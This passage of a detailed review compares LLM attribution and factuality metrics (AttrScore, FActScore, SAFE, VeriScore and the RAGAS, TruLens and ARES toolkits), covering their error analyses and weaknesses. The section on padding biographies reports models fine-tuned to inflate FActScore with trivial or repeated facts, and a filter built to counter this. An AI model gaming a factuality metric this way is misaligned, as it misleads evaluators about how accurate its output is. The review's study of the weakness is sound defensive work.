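Fine-tuning still helped on real answers. It raised Vicuna-13B from 41.4% to 72.1% on New Bing, and a Flan-T5 model with only 770 million parameters reached 64.5%, well above ChatGPT. Of the training data compared, the simulated question-answering examples and the fact-checking examples helped most.

### The Amazon salary and other mistakes

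Yue and colleagues read all of GPT-4's zero-shot errors. The percentages they report fit a total of 36 errors, which matches a score of 85.1% on 242 answers.

The AttrScore paper attributes 30.6% of the errors to overlooked details. One answer states that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhea. The reference describes a doctor who recommended tomatoes for these complaints, but the quoted part gives no date. GPT-4 accepted the answer and repeated "the early 1800s" in its explanation, as if the reference contained it.

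Another 22.2% involve misunderstanding the labels. In one example, New Bing answered that Rockstar Games had not officially announced a release date for GTA 6. The reference gives an estimated date and adds that "there is no official confirmation", which supports the answer. GPT-4 chose "extrapolatory" because the reference did not confirm an official announcement, although the answer was that there had been none.

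Another 13.9% involve numerical or logical comparisons. New Bing gave the average salary of a software engineer at Amazon as $131,930, citing the job site Indeed, but the reference gives $132,147. GPT-4 labeled the answer attributable because the figures were "very close", while the annotators labeled it contradictory. The answer attributes an exact figure to a source that gives a different one, even if most readers wouldn't care about the $217 difference. The AIS instructions are just as strict about details, so AIS raters should reject the answer too.

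In the remaining third, GPT-4 tended to miss cues in the reference and may have relied on what it had learned in training. The same problem accounted for 79.4% of ChatGPT's errors. For example, ChatGPT accepted the claim that the computer scientist Andrew Ng was an author of a paper, although the author list in the reference didn't include him.

### The wording of the prompt

Prompted judges are easy to set up, but their results depend heavily on the instruction. The Ohio State group wrote a prompt specifically for attribution, with definitions of both error labels, and compared it with shorter prompts for related tasks. These are the percentages of New Bing answers that ChatGPT labelled correctly:

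| Prompt | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| NLI | 61.7 | 56.1 |
| Fact-checking | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Detecting invented details in summaries | 58.1 | 50.6 |

Without examples, the prompt that described the task most fully did worst, 16.6 points below the NLI prompt. Yue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had seen tasks like NLI and fact-checking during its training. But on the simulated set with three examples, the NLI prompt came last, at 35.8%, and the fact-checking prompt came first, at 43.2%. ChatGPT's scores in the main results are averages over all four prompts, so a group that uses a single prompt should not expect to reproduce them.

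Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran the fine-tuned 3B judge on 802 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims. With their own prompt, it accepted 94% of the supported claims but rejected only 48% of the unsupported ones. With a more standard prompt, the figures were 87% and 72%. (AttrScore's training data include SciFact, so both results may be too favourable.)

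### How far to trust the 85%

GPT-4's 85.1% measures agreement with the people who designed the labels, whereas AIS used separately trained raters. Yue and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed. Like the AIS experts, these annotators may have been stricter than trained raters, who might have accepted the Amazon answer. Sampling error alone gives the 85.1% a range of about 80% to 89%.

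New Bing ran on GPT-4, so GPT-4 was partly judging its own work. It might add a detail from memory when writing an answer, then rate the same detail as plausible when checking one. Yue and colleagues advise caution for this reason. The bias can't have been overwhelming, since GPT-4 recognized most of the extrapolatory answers, but their results don't show how large it was. Repeating the test on answers from an unrelated model would have helped. The 75.2% for the fine-tuned Flan-T5 3B avoids this problem but not the others.

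### Reuse of the model, the data and the labels

Later groups reused AttrScore's trained models more than its three labels. The 3B judge is available on Hugging Face under an Apache 2.0 licence. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) used it to check citations in answers to scientific questions, combining the model and its original attribution prompt with ALCE's formulas for citation recall and precision. Those formulas use only a yes or no, so the distinction between extrapolatory and contradictory answers does not affect OpenScholar's scores. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), one of the institutions behind the paper, announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that *Nature* had accepted it.

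Such scores depend on the judge. Goo and colleagues ran two judges on 300 citations from answers to OpenScholar's benchmark questions. AttrScore, with their lenient prompt, accepted 95.7% of the citations, while a DeBERTa entailment model accepted 82.3%.

*Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering* (2024) combines the verdicts of the 3B and 11B Flan-T5 judges to reduce false positives. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) merges AttrScore's two error labels and compares AttrScore with the TRUE classifier and another model, MiniCheck, on its own labelled answers. It selects either TRUE or MiniCheck for each of its three datasets.

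*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reused 162 of the New Bing examples in a larger benchmark, again with only "attributable" and "not attributable" as labels.

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) includes AttrScore among the judges it tests but uses four labels of its own: supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. A prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) uses the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", which looks like AttrScore's scheme with slightly different names. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because NLI and fact-checking datasets had used similar sets of three labels for years.

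## FActScore: scoring single facts instead of whole answers

AttrScore separates two kinds of unsupported answer, but it gives an answer with one wrong detail the same label as one that is wrong throughout. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a metric, FActScore, that instead breaks a long text into short statements and calculates the percentage that a chosen source supports.

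### Where FActScore leaves AIS

The FActScore paper cites AIS and RARR as taking "the strictest definition of support". Min and colleagues object that an all-or-nothing rule gives the same zero to a biography with one mistake and one that is almost entirely wrong. They also reject a "partially supported" label, because its definition may be subjective and lead to low agreement. They consider even sentences too coarse, since ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

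FActScore's unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. FActScore compares it to the small content units that researchers already used to evaluate summaries, so neither the unit nor the rater instructions come from AIS.

Let $y$ be a model's reply to a prompt $x$, $A_y$ the list of atomic facts in the reply, and $C$ the source. The score of one reply is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

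and the FActScore of a model $M$ is the average over all prompts that it did not decline to answer:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

Suppose a reply contains ten facts and the source supports nine of them. The reply gets 0 under AIS and 0.9 under FActScore. If the ten facts are spread over four sentences, RARR's raters would give it 0.75, because only the sentence with the unsupported fact fails.

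FActScore weights every reply equally, regardless of length. If the source supports 9 of 10 facts in one biography and 20 of 40 in another, the model scores 70%, although the source supports only 58% of all its facts. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less or by refusing to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

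The definition makes three assumptions:

1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
2. All facts are equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and English Wikipedia as the source because these roughly satisfy the assumptions. The second assumption is hard to justify even for biographies, since getting a person's profession wrong counts no more than getting the title of a minor film wrong.

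FActScore also differs from AIS in who chooses the source. Under AIS the system being tested provides it, but under FActScore the evaluator does, so FActScore does not measure whether a system's citations support its statements. In this respect it is closer to LaMDA's groundedness, with Wikipedia in place of an open search. PerplexityAI, a search engine that Min and colleagues tested, did cite web pages, but 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones had citations, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in judging whether Wikipedia supported a sentence.

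### 183 biographies from each system

For the human study, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, balanced across four world regions and five levels of fame. They prompted InstructGPT (a predecessor of ChatGPT), ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each person. InstructGPT split the biographies into facts, and human annotators then split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

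Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Min and colleagues hired these annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience, on Upwork for $15 to $25 an hour after a two-hour qualification test. They could search all of Wikipedia but had to ignore other sources and their own knowledge. Two people independently labelled 10% of the data, and one person labelled each remaining biography.

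| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per reply | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Refusals | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| The same without irrelevant facts | 49.5% | 64.5% | 85.4% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The fourth row follows from the published label counts, which also show that irrelevant facts count against a system. They lower PerplexityAI's score by 14 points. Some were about the wrong person or copied from an unrelated search result, and others depend on an earlier mistake. For example, one biography of the singer Ylona Garcia wrongly gives her a role in a television programme. "Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera is a TV show" is true, but the annotators marked it as irrelevant because she wasn't in it, so two facts count against the system because of one mistake.

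Annotators agreed 88% to 96% of the time, which is high, but these figures come from biographies of only about 18 people and include agreement by chance. If they cover all three labels, the label counts imply a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. Agreement fell as the systems got better. Annotators also started from the same machine-made list of facts, which removed one possible source of disagreement.

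Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to facts that are debatable, contrary to their first assumption. For example, Wikipedia reports that England called up the cricketer Jack Leach on 16 March 2018 and that he made his debut in the second Test. It is debatable whether this supports the claim "He made his Test debut for England in March 2018." AIS raters had similar trouble with inference, so scoring smaller units does not remove the problem.

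The annotators' instructions also require them to consider some of the context lost when a sentence is split into facts. If a sentence says Marie Curie was at the Sorbonne when she won a Nobel Prize, the fact "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" counts as supported only if she was there at that time. An automatic judge that receives the fact without its sentence can't apply this rule.

### The estimator and its "less than 2%" error

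Human labels cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator with three steps:

1. **Split.** InstructGPT turns each sentence into a list of facts, following worked examples in its prompt.
2. **Retrieve.** A search model picks the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The default is GTR, the neural search method that Attributed QA had also used.
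3. **Judge.** A language model receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?"

The judge is either ChatGPT or a small version of LLaMA, Meta's open model. LLaMA can be combined with a second check called nonparametric probability. This check hides each word of the fact in turn, uses a collection of text to estimate how likely the hidden word is, and averages these estimates. The combined judge accepts a fact only if LLaMA accepts it and the average is above a cut-off. FActScore does not use the TRUE classifier in any of these judges.

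The paper reports an error rate of less than 2%. This is the difference in percentage points between a system's estimated score and its human score, not the share of facts the judge got wrong. The table shows the estimated scores, with the errors in brackets.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
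| LLaMA with nonparametric probability | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| Random guessing | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |

No single judge keeps the error under 2% for all three systems. An evaluator has to use the combined LLaMA judge for InstructGPT and ChatGPT and a different one for PerplexityAI, and can only identify that as the right choice by checking the human scores. With one judge throughout, the average error is about 4 points. When ChatGPT judges its own biographies, its estimate is only slightly closer to the human score of 58% than random guessing, which always gives 50% and so happens to be close in this case.

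Min and colleagues advise running both main variants on a new system and reporting how well they correlate. That is sensible, but it would not have resolved the difference of more than 10 points between the two variants' scores for PerplexityAI.

Both variants ranked the three systems correctly but were less accurate about the gaps between them. Human annotators scored PerplexityAI 13.2 points above ChatGPT, while the gap was 2.9 points with the combined LLaMA judge and 7.2 with the ChatGPT judge.

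The only test outside biographies was very small. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarize ten papers on natural language processing and checked the facts in the summaries against a collection of such papers. The estimator gave a score of 73.6% and the researchers gave 66.2%, so the estimator was 7.4 points too high.

### Verdicts on single facts

An appendix to the paper reports F1 scores for how well the judges identified individual facts that humans had not marked as supported. The judges received human-corrected facts, so mistakes in splitting the text into facts don't affect these scores.

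| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA with nonparametric probability | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately for all three systems, but the combined LLaMA judge came closer to the human average for two of them. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, while LLaMA wrongly accepted some facts and wrongly rejected others, so its mistakes canceled out in the average.

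On the ChatGPT biographies, the combined LLaMA judge got about a quarter of its verdicts wrong, but its average was only 0.4 points off because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled. With an average that close, it must have rejected about as many facts as the humans did, roughly 41% of the total. Its F1 of 70.5 means that about three in ten of those rejections were wrong and that it missed a similar number of facts it should have rejected.

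F1 was lowest for PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems. This is partly because rare errors are harder to find without false alarms, as the first row shows. Even so, it makes such a judge less reliable for finding the remaining errors of a good system.

Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes ChatGPT made as a judge. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. For example, a judge may need the whole page, not just five passages, to reject a claim that an actor appeared in a film. In another 17%, irrelevant passages led ChatGPT to the wrong judgment, and in 7% the fact made no sense without its context. A better judge would therefore fix only some of the mistakes. LLaMA's judgments also showed bias. It accepted that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, presumably because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

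### The same biographies with open models

Min and colleagues then scored biographies that twelve language models had written of 500 other people, along with human-written ones. Scores from the two main variants correlated at 0.99. This is weaker support than it looks, because both variants use the same splitter and search method, and nobody labelled these biographies by hand. The variants also rank different models first. With ChatGPT as judge, GPT-4 scores 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%, while with the combined LLaMA judge they score 59.9% and 60.4%.

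Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the estimator so that it runs on any suitable model from Hugging Face. They had two good reasons, namely that the original needs a commercial model for splitting and that the original LLaMA weights have become hard to get. They tested four open judges against the human scores from 2023:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of errors |
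|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

Gemma does about as well as the original judges. The combined LLaMA judge's errors sum to 11.7 points, and ChatGPT's sum to 12.7. The paper's text calls negative errors underestimates, but the listed scores show that they are overestimates. All four judges ranked the three systems correctly, even Olmo, which overestimated InstructGPT by almost 25 points, so ranking these systems is evidently an easy test.

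Lage and Ostermann then scored ten of the models from 2023 with Olmo as splitter and Gemma as judge. Their scores correlate at over 0.99 with both original variants, and the ranking is the same as with ChatGPT as judge. But the scores themselves are very different. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% with the original variants and 50.1% with the new set-up. A FActScore is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the splitter and the judge, and scores from different set-ups shouldn't be compared. The correlation is with the earlier automatic scores, not with human ones, and Lage and Ostermann did not report how often their judges were right about single facts.

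### How the splitter changes the score

If a model gets the year wrong in the sentence "Alfred Hitchcock passed away on April 29, 1980", it scores 0 out of 1 when the splitter keeps the sentence whole, but 3 out of 4 when the splitter produces separate facts for the death, the month, the day and the year. The definition of an atomic fact does not specify which split is right.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured the effect on the same 6,000 biographies by varying the splitter while keeping the judge fixed. They compared several language-model prompts with a method based on a grammatical parser. Results for four of the splitters are below. WiCE is a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, and the third prompt is their own.

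| Splitter | Facts per biography | Facts that follow from the original sentence | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Parser-based | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The quality of the facts affected the average score more than their number did. Two of the prompts gave exactly the same average, although one produced more than twice as many facts. The parser-based method scored about 11 points lower than FActScore's own prompt, partly because it invented statements such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". When the judge rejects such a statement, the model that wrote the biography loses points for an error it didn't make. The choice of method can also change a ranking. GPT-4 scores 3.7 points above ChatGPT with FActScore's prompt but 1.2 points below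 it with the parser.

Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any fact that the original sentence does not support before checking the rest. This is an easy way to filter out facts that the splitter wrongly added, but it can't restore facts that it missed.

Nested facts are a subtler problem because a single mistake can count as one error or several, and neither count is obviously fair. One worked example in FActScore's prompt splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into five overlapping facts, starting with "Collins became an astronaut" and "Collins became one of the third group of astronauts" and ending with a version that adds NASA and the year 1963. If only the year were wrong, the model would still get four of the five facts right, but if Collins had never been an astronaut, all five would be wrong.

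Newer language models seem to split text into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 machine-split claims by hand. One misstated the original, and another 13 needed context to make sense. *ElementCheck* (2026), however, argues that splitting by language models often adds noise, and proposes checking sentences at a level of detail that depends on their complexity. The two papers are compatible, since 410 claims from 15 replies are a small sample and a faithful claim can still be too large or too small for the judge.

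According to earlier work summarized in *CREDENCE* (2026), the best size for a claim depends on which judge checks it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore trains the splitter to suit the judge. CREDENCE reports that this raises F1, averaged over the labels, by up to 6.24 points. But if a benchmark replaces its judge, it may then need a new splitter as well, which makes scores even harder to compare over time.

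### Padding a biography with trivial facts

Because FActScore is a percentage, a model can raise it by adding facts that are certain to be true. A biography with 5 supported facts out of 10 scores 50%. If the model adds ten statements such as "she is a person" or "she is known for her work", it scores 75% without telling the reader anything more.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could learn this trick. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write either trivial or repetitive biographies. They also built Core, a filter that selects which facts to score before they reach the judge. It never keeps two facts if one entails the other, and it gives priority to facts that would surprise someone who knew only trivialities, such as that the biography's subject exists.

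| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |

Without the Core filter, GPT-2 writing trivialities gets a higher FActScore than GPT-4 got in any of the set-ups above, although the biographies were of different people and a different judge scored them. Core reduces GPT-2's score to almost zero and takes only a few points off normal biographies, so it seems to work as intended.

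Jiang and colleagues showed that their filtered metric reacts as it should to deliberately bad text. They did not compare its scores with human ratings, so their results don't show whether people would call the same facts informative. Ordinary models do not usually write such text, but the risk is greater when developers train a model to get a high FActScore, because padding is an easy way to raise the score.

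### SAFE brings the method back to Google

In 2024, researchers at Google published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (the last two columns of the table above). In this case, Google borrowed from an outside metric. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt unchanged, apart from a short task description added at the start.

SAFE checks facts against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. FActScore's splitter leaves pronouns in place, producing facts such as "His notable film credits include The Game." A judge with the right person's page can check that fact, but it is useless as a web search. SAFE therefore has a language model rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, and then checks whether the fact is relevant to the question. SAFE leaves irrelevant facts out of the score, whereas in FActScore's human data they count against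 the system.

Song and colleagues ran SAFE's splitting steps on five texts with 211 claims. The relevance check removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant. One wrongly removed claim gave the construction date of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles.

Although Google applied SAFE to 38 topics, it tested SAFE's accuracy only on FActScore's labelled biographies. Those labels record whether Wikipedia supports a claim, whereas SAFE searches the whole web. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and found support outside Wikipedia for three, including one about a memoir listed on Google Books. SAFE could correctly accept such a claim and still disagree with the human label, so counting every disagreement as an error somewhat overstates its errors. The labels also don't show how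 well SAFE judges text on other subjects.

*FactAlign* (2024) replaced the Google Search step in SAFE with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts of supported facts correlated at 0.93 with those from the original SAFE, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. The researchers considered the effect very small, but with a correlation of 0.82, the two versions could still differ meaningfully in which errors they find.

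### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

Both metrics are designed to check every statement in a text. That works for biographies but not for every kind of answer. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer that compares a plant pigment to a superhero cape. No source will support the comparison, so it lowers the score although it isn't a factual error. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state and include the details needed to identify it. It uses the neighbouring sentences to fill in names during extraction, so it needs no separate rewriting step.

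VeriScore also adopts SAFE's way of penalizing short answers. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in a reply, $N$ the number of all claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{N} \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the score is 0 if $S$ is 0. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in all the replies for a subject, which was 26 for biographies. The earlier reply with nine supported claims out of ten then scores 0.50, because it is short. A reply with 26 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.79. FActScore would give them 0.90 and 0.65 and reverse the order. Song and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether longer answers are better. Another awkward consequence is that $K$ depends on the other systems in the comparison, so adding a few talkative models can lower the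 score of a model whose replies have not changed.

Three human raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison was not quite fair to SAFE, because the raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

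In a separate study, annotators checked 320 claims against the top ten Google results for each and judged 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Three annotators labelled each claim in a subset of 50, and all three agreed on 82% of them. After Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported", a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.84 on the human labels.

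Song and colleagues searched further for evidence on 15 claims that human annotators had labeled inconclusive. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, and judged two too vague to check. They could not settle the other 11. An "unsupported" label is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, and a score of 60% on subjects like these is compatible with very few false statements.

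Some claims can't be split into smaller ones without losing part of their meaning. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A judge could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory had strengthened the reputation. Claims from answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's facts about people.

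Scores on biographies also don't reliably predict scores on other subjects. Qwen 1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters scored 14.1 on biographies, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet scored 37.6. On "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, Qwen scored slightly higher, with 57.9 to Claude's 56.2. A small model has memorized few details about obscure people but can still explain common things.

### The metrics in 2026

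Later papers have kept the metrics' names but changed the set-ups. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a "FActScore" for which DeepSeek-V3 both splits the text into facts and labels each one "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive". Its questions cover subjects from a set of Wikipedia articles, not only people. The formula is the same, but the scores are not comparable with those from 2023. The paper's method for calculating confidence intervals is an improvement worth copying, because it resamples whole subjects instead of single facts. Facts in the same reply tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent would make the score look too precise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) similarly uses VeriScore with GPT-5 in place of the models that Song and colleagues tested against human labels.

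*DeepFact* (2026) needs a single verdict for each sentence of a research report, so it combines the verdicts on individual claims. For VeriScore, it counts a sentence as supported only if every claim in it is supported. This applies to sentences the same all-or-nothing rule that FActScore was designed to avoid. It also compounds the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and the errors are independent, a sentence with four supported claims fails with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

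## Faithfulness and groundedness scores in RAG evaluation toolkits

FActScore checks a text against a source that the evaluator chooses. RAG systems already retrieve passages for every question, so several toolkits use those passages as the source. RAGAS calls the resulting score faithfulness, ARES calls it answer faithfulness, and TruLens calls it groundedness. All three estimate how well the retrieved passages support an answer, but they split answers and combine verdicts differently.

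### From an answer to a score

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced RAGAS as a way to evaluate RAG systems without reference answers. Its faithfulness score takes four steps:

1. **Input.** The toolkit takes the user's question, the retrieved passages and the system's answer.
2. **Split.** A language model receives the question and the answer, with an instruction to "create one or more statements from each sentence".
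3. **Judge.** The model then receives the passages and all the statements together. It has to explain each verdict briefly before answering yes or no.
4. **Average.** The score is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements.

Ragas' current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, gives the example answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879." The passage used to check it describes Einstein as German-born but gives his date of birth as 14 March. The model splits the answer into one statement about the country and one about the date. The passage supports only the first, so the score is 0.5.

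The formula has not changed since 2023, but the documentation's examples use GPT-4o mini instead of the GPT-3.5 that Es and colleagues used. Users can also replace the language model in the third step with a newer version of Vectara's HHEM classifier.

In another example in the documentation, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place. The answer gives 15 January 1967 and scores a perfect 1.0. The passage gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" but never uses the name Super Bowl, so a reader has to know already that this was the same game. The AIS experts rejected the answer about John Mayer for relying on this kind of outside knowledge, so they might well have rejected this one.

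TruLens began at TruEra, and its developers now publish their tests through the data company Snowflake. The current TruLens reference describes a groundedness function that splits the answer into sentences and removes trivial ones such as "Hi." According to Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025), an LLM judge then compares each remaining statement with all the retrieved passages. It must describe the supporting evidence before giving a score from 0 to 3. The software rescales these scores to between 0 and 1, so a 2 becomes two thirds, and then averages them.

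TruLens's groundedness prompt gives admissions of ignorance, such as "I don't know", the maximum score of 3, so a system that gave this reply to every question would be scored as perfectly grounded. LaMDA's groundedness metric excludes such replies. TruLens now also offers a variant that first checks whether the passages answer the question and, if they do, gives "I don't know" a low score.

TruLens has changed more than RAGAS. TruLens' *Stock Feedback Functions* page from April 2024 describes a version in which the language model processed the whole answer at once. Users could choose an NLI model instead. A separate function scored each statement by its best evidence and averaged the scores, much as RARR did. TruLens' *Release History* shows that the developers later removed this averaging step from users' code.

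*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) uses a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa as its judge, fine-tuned for each subject area. The judge takes the question, one retrieved passage and the whole answer, without splitting it, and outputs a single yes or no.

ARES trains its judge on questions and answers that Google's Flan-T5 generates from passages in the subject area. The unfaithful examples are answers generated for other passages or answers generated to contradict the passage. As with AttrScore's training data, these errors are probably cruder than real ones. ARES averages the judge's verdicts over a sample of answers, then corrects the average with a small set of human labels.

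| | RAGAS | TruLens | ARES | AIS raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Short statement | Sentence | Whole answer | Whole answer |
| Verdict on each unit | Yes or no | 0 to 3 | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Score of one answer | Share of supported statements | Mean of rescaled scores | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1, by majority |
| The Einstein answer | 0.5 | Depends on the grade for partial support | 0, if the judge is right | 0 |

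ARES comes closest to AIS's all-or-nothing rule, while RAGAS comes closest to FActScore's percentage. A developer can convert the percentage to a pass or fail by setting a cut-off, but the usual cut-offs are lenient. MLflow, a platform for developing machine-learning applications, includes TruLens' groundedness score with a default pass mark of 0.5. An answer with six supported sentences out of ten would pass in MLflow but fail under AIS.

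### Citations and shared words

ARES has the clearest link to Google's work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite AIS and use its human labels to test their judge, but the judge and its training examples are their own. They also cite FActScore, AttrScore and ALCE, but not LaMDA or TRUE.

Es and colleagues cite FActScore but none of the three Google projects. They list it among approaches that check text against an external knowledge base, and object that such a knowledge base is not always available. Still, RAGAS's score has the same formula as FActScore's score for a single reply, with the retrieved passages in place of Wikipedia. The FActScore paper appeared a few months earlier, so some influence is likely, but Es and colleagues don't describe their method as an adaptation, and they use a different prompt to split the text.

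No borrowing is documented for TruLens. Snowflake's account of the groundedness judge cites none of the four, although the prompt uses the words "entailment or groundedness". The title slide of *Grounding*, a Stanford lecture (Datta, Mitchell and Taly, 2023), lists Anupam Datta of TruEra beside Ankur Taly of Google. This indicates some personal contact, but it doesn't show that either company took a metric from the other.

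TruLens and TRUE do have some test data in common. TruLens' *Groundedness Evaluations* describes an early test on SummEval, the collection of news summaries that TRUE also includes. But SummEval existed before both, and they convert its ratings differently. TruLens rescales the consistency scores to between 0 and 1, while TRUE turns them into yes-or-no labels. (The TruLens page also gives the number of summaries as 16,000 instead of 1,600.)

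The toolkit meaning of groundedness is now common. DeepEval, another toolkit, describes faithfulness and groundedness as two names for the same thing. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists faithfulness as a score based on counting claims. Even Google has adopted it in a commercial product. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores an answer only against texts the customer supplies, and counts a claim as grounded only if those texts fully entail it.

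### A faithful answer from a wrong passage

Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened. The chatbot retrieves a page with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", a misprint for 1889, and answers "1899".

RAGAS finds one statement and one passage that supports it, so the score is 1.0. TruLens should give the sentence the full 3 points, and ARES should accept the answer. AIS raters should accept it too, but a LaMDA rater would search for the date, find 1889, and mark the response as unsupported. If the chatbot ignored the page and answered "1889" from memory, every verdict would flip.

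A developer may well want the toolkit's score, because it shows that the language model followed its instructions and that the document is at fault. But it would be a mistake to report the score as a measure of truth. TruLens' *The RAG Triad* acknowledges part of this problem. It describes a system that passes its three checks as free of hallucinations "up to the limit of its knowledge base", and adds that the answers are accurate if the database contains only accurate information.

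Even if every document is correct, a grounded answer can be wrong because the search returned the wrong page. For example, a question about when another tower opened could retrieve a page about the Blackpool Tower, and the answer "It opened in 1894" would be grounded in that page. TruLens separately scores whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, which should catch this error if the judge detects that the page is about a different tower.

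Groundedness as the toolkits define it is also looser than attribution to a cited passage. If an answer cites passage 1 for a claim that only passage 2 supports, TruLens's groundedness score still accepts the claim because it checks the claim against all the passages together. The current TruLens reference therefore includes a separate "citation attribution" check, which fails an answer if a numbered citation points to the wrong passage. This check is closer to what ALCE measures, although it ignores claims without citations.

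### WikiEval compares two answers

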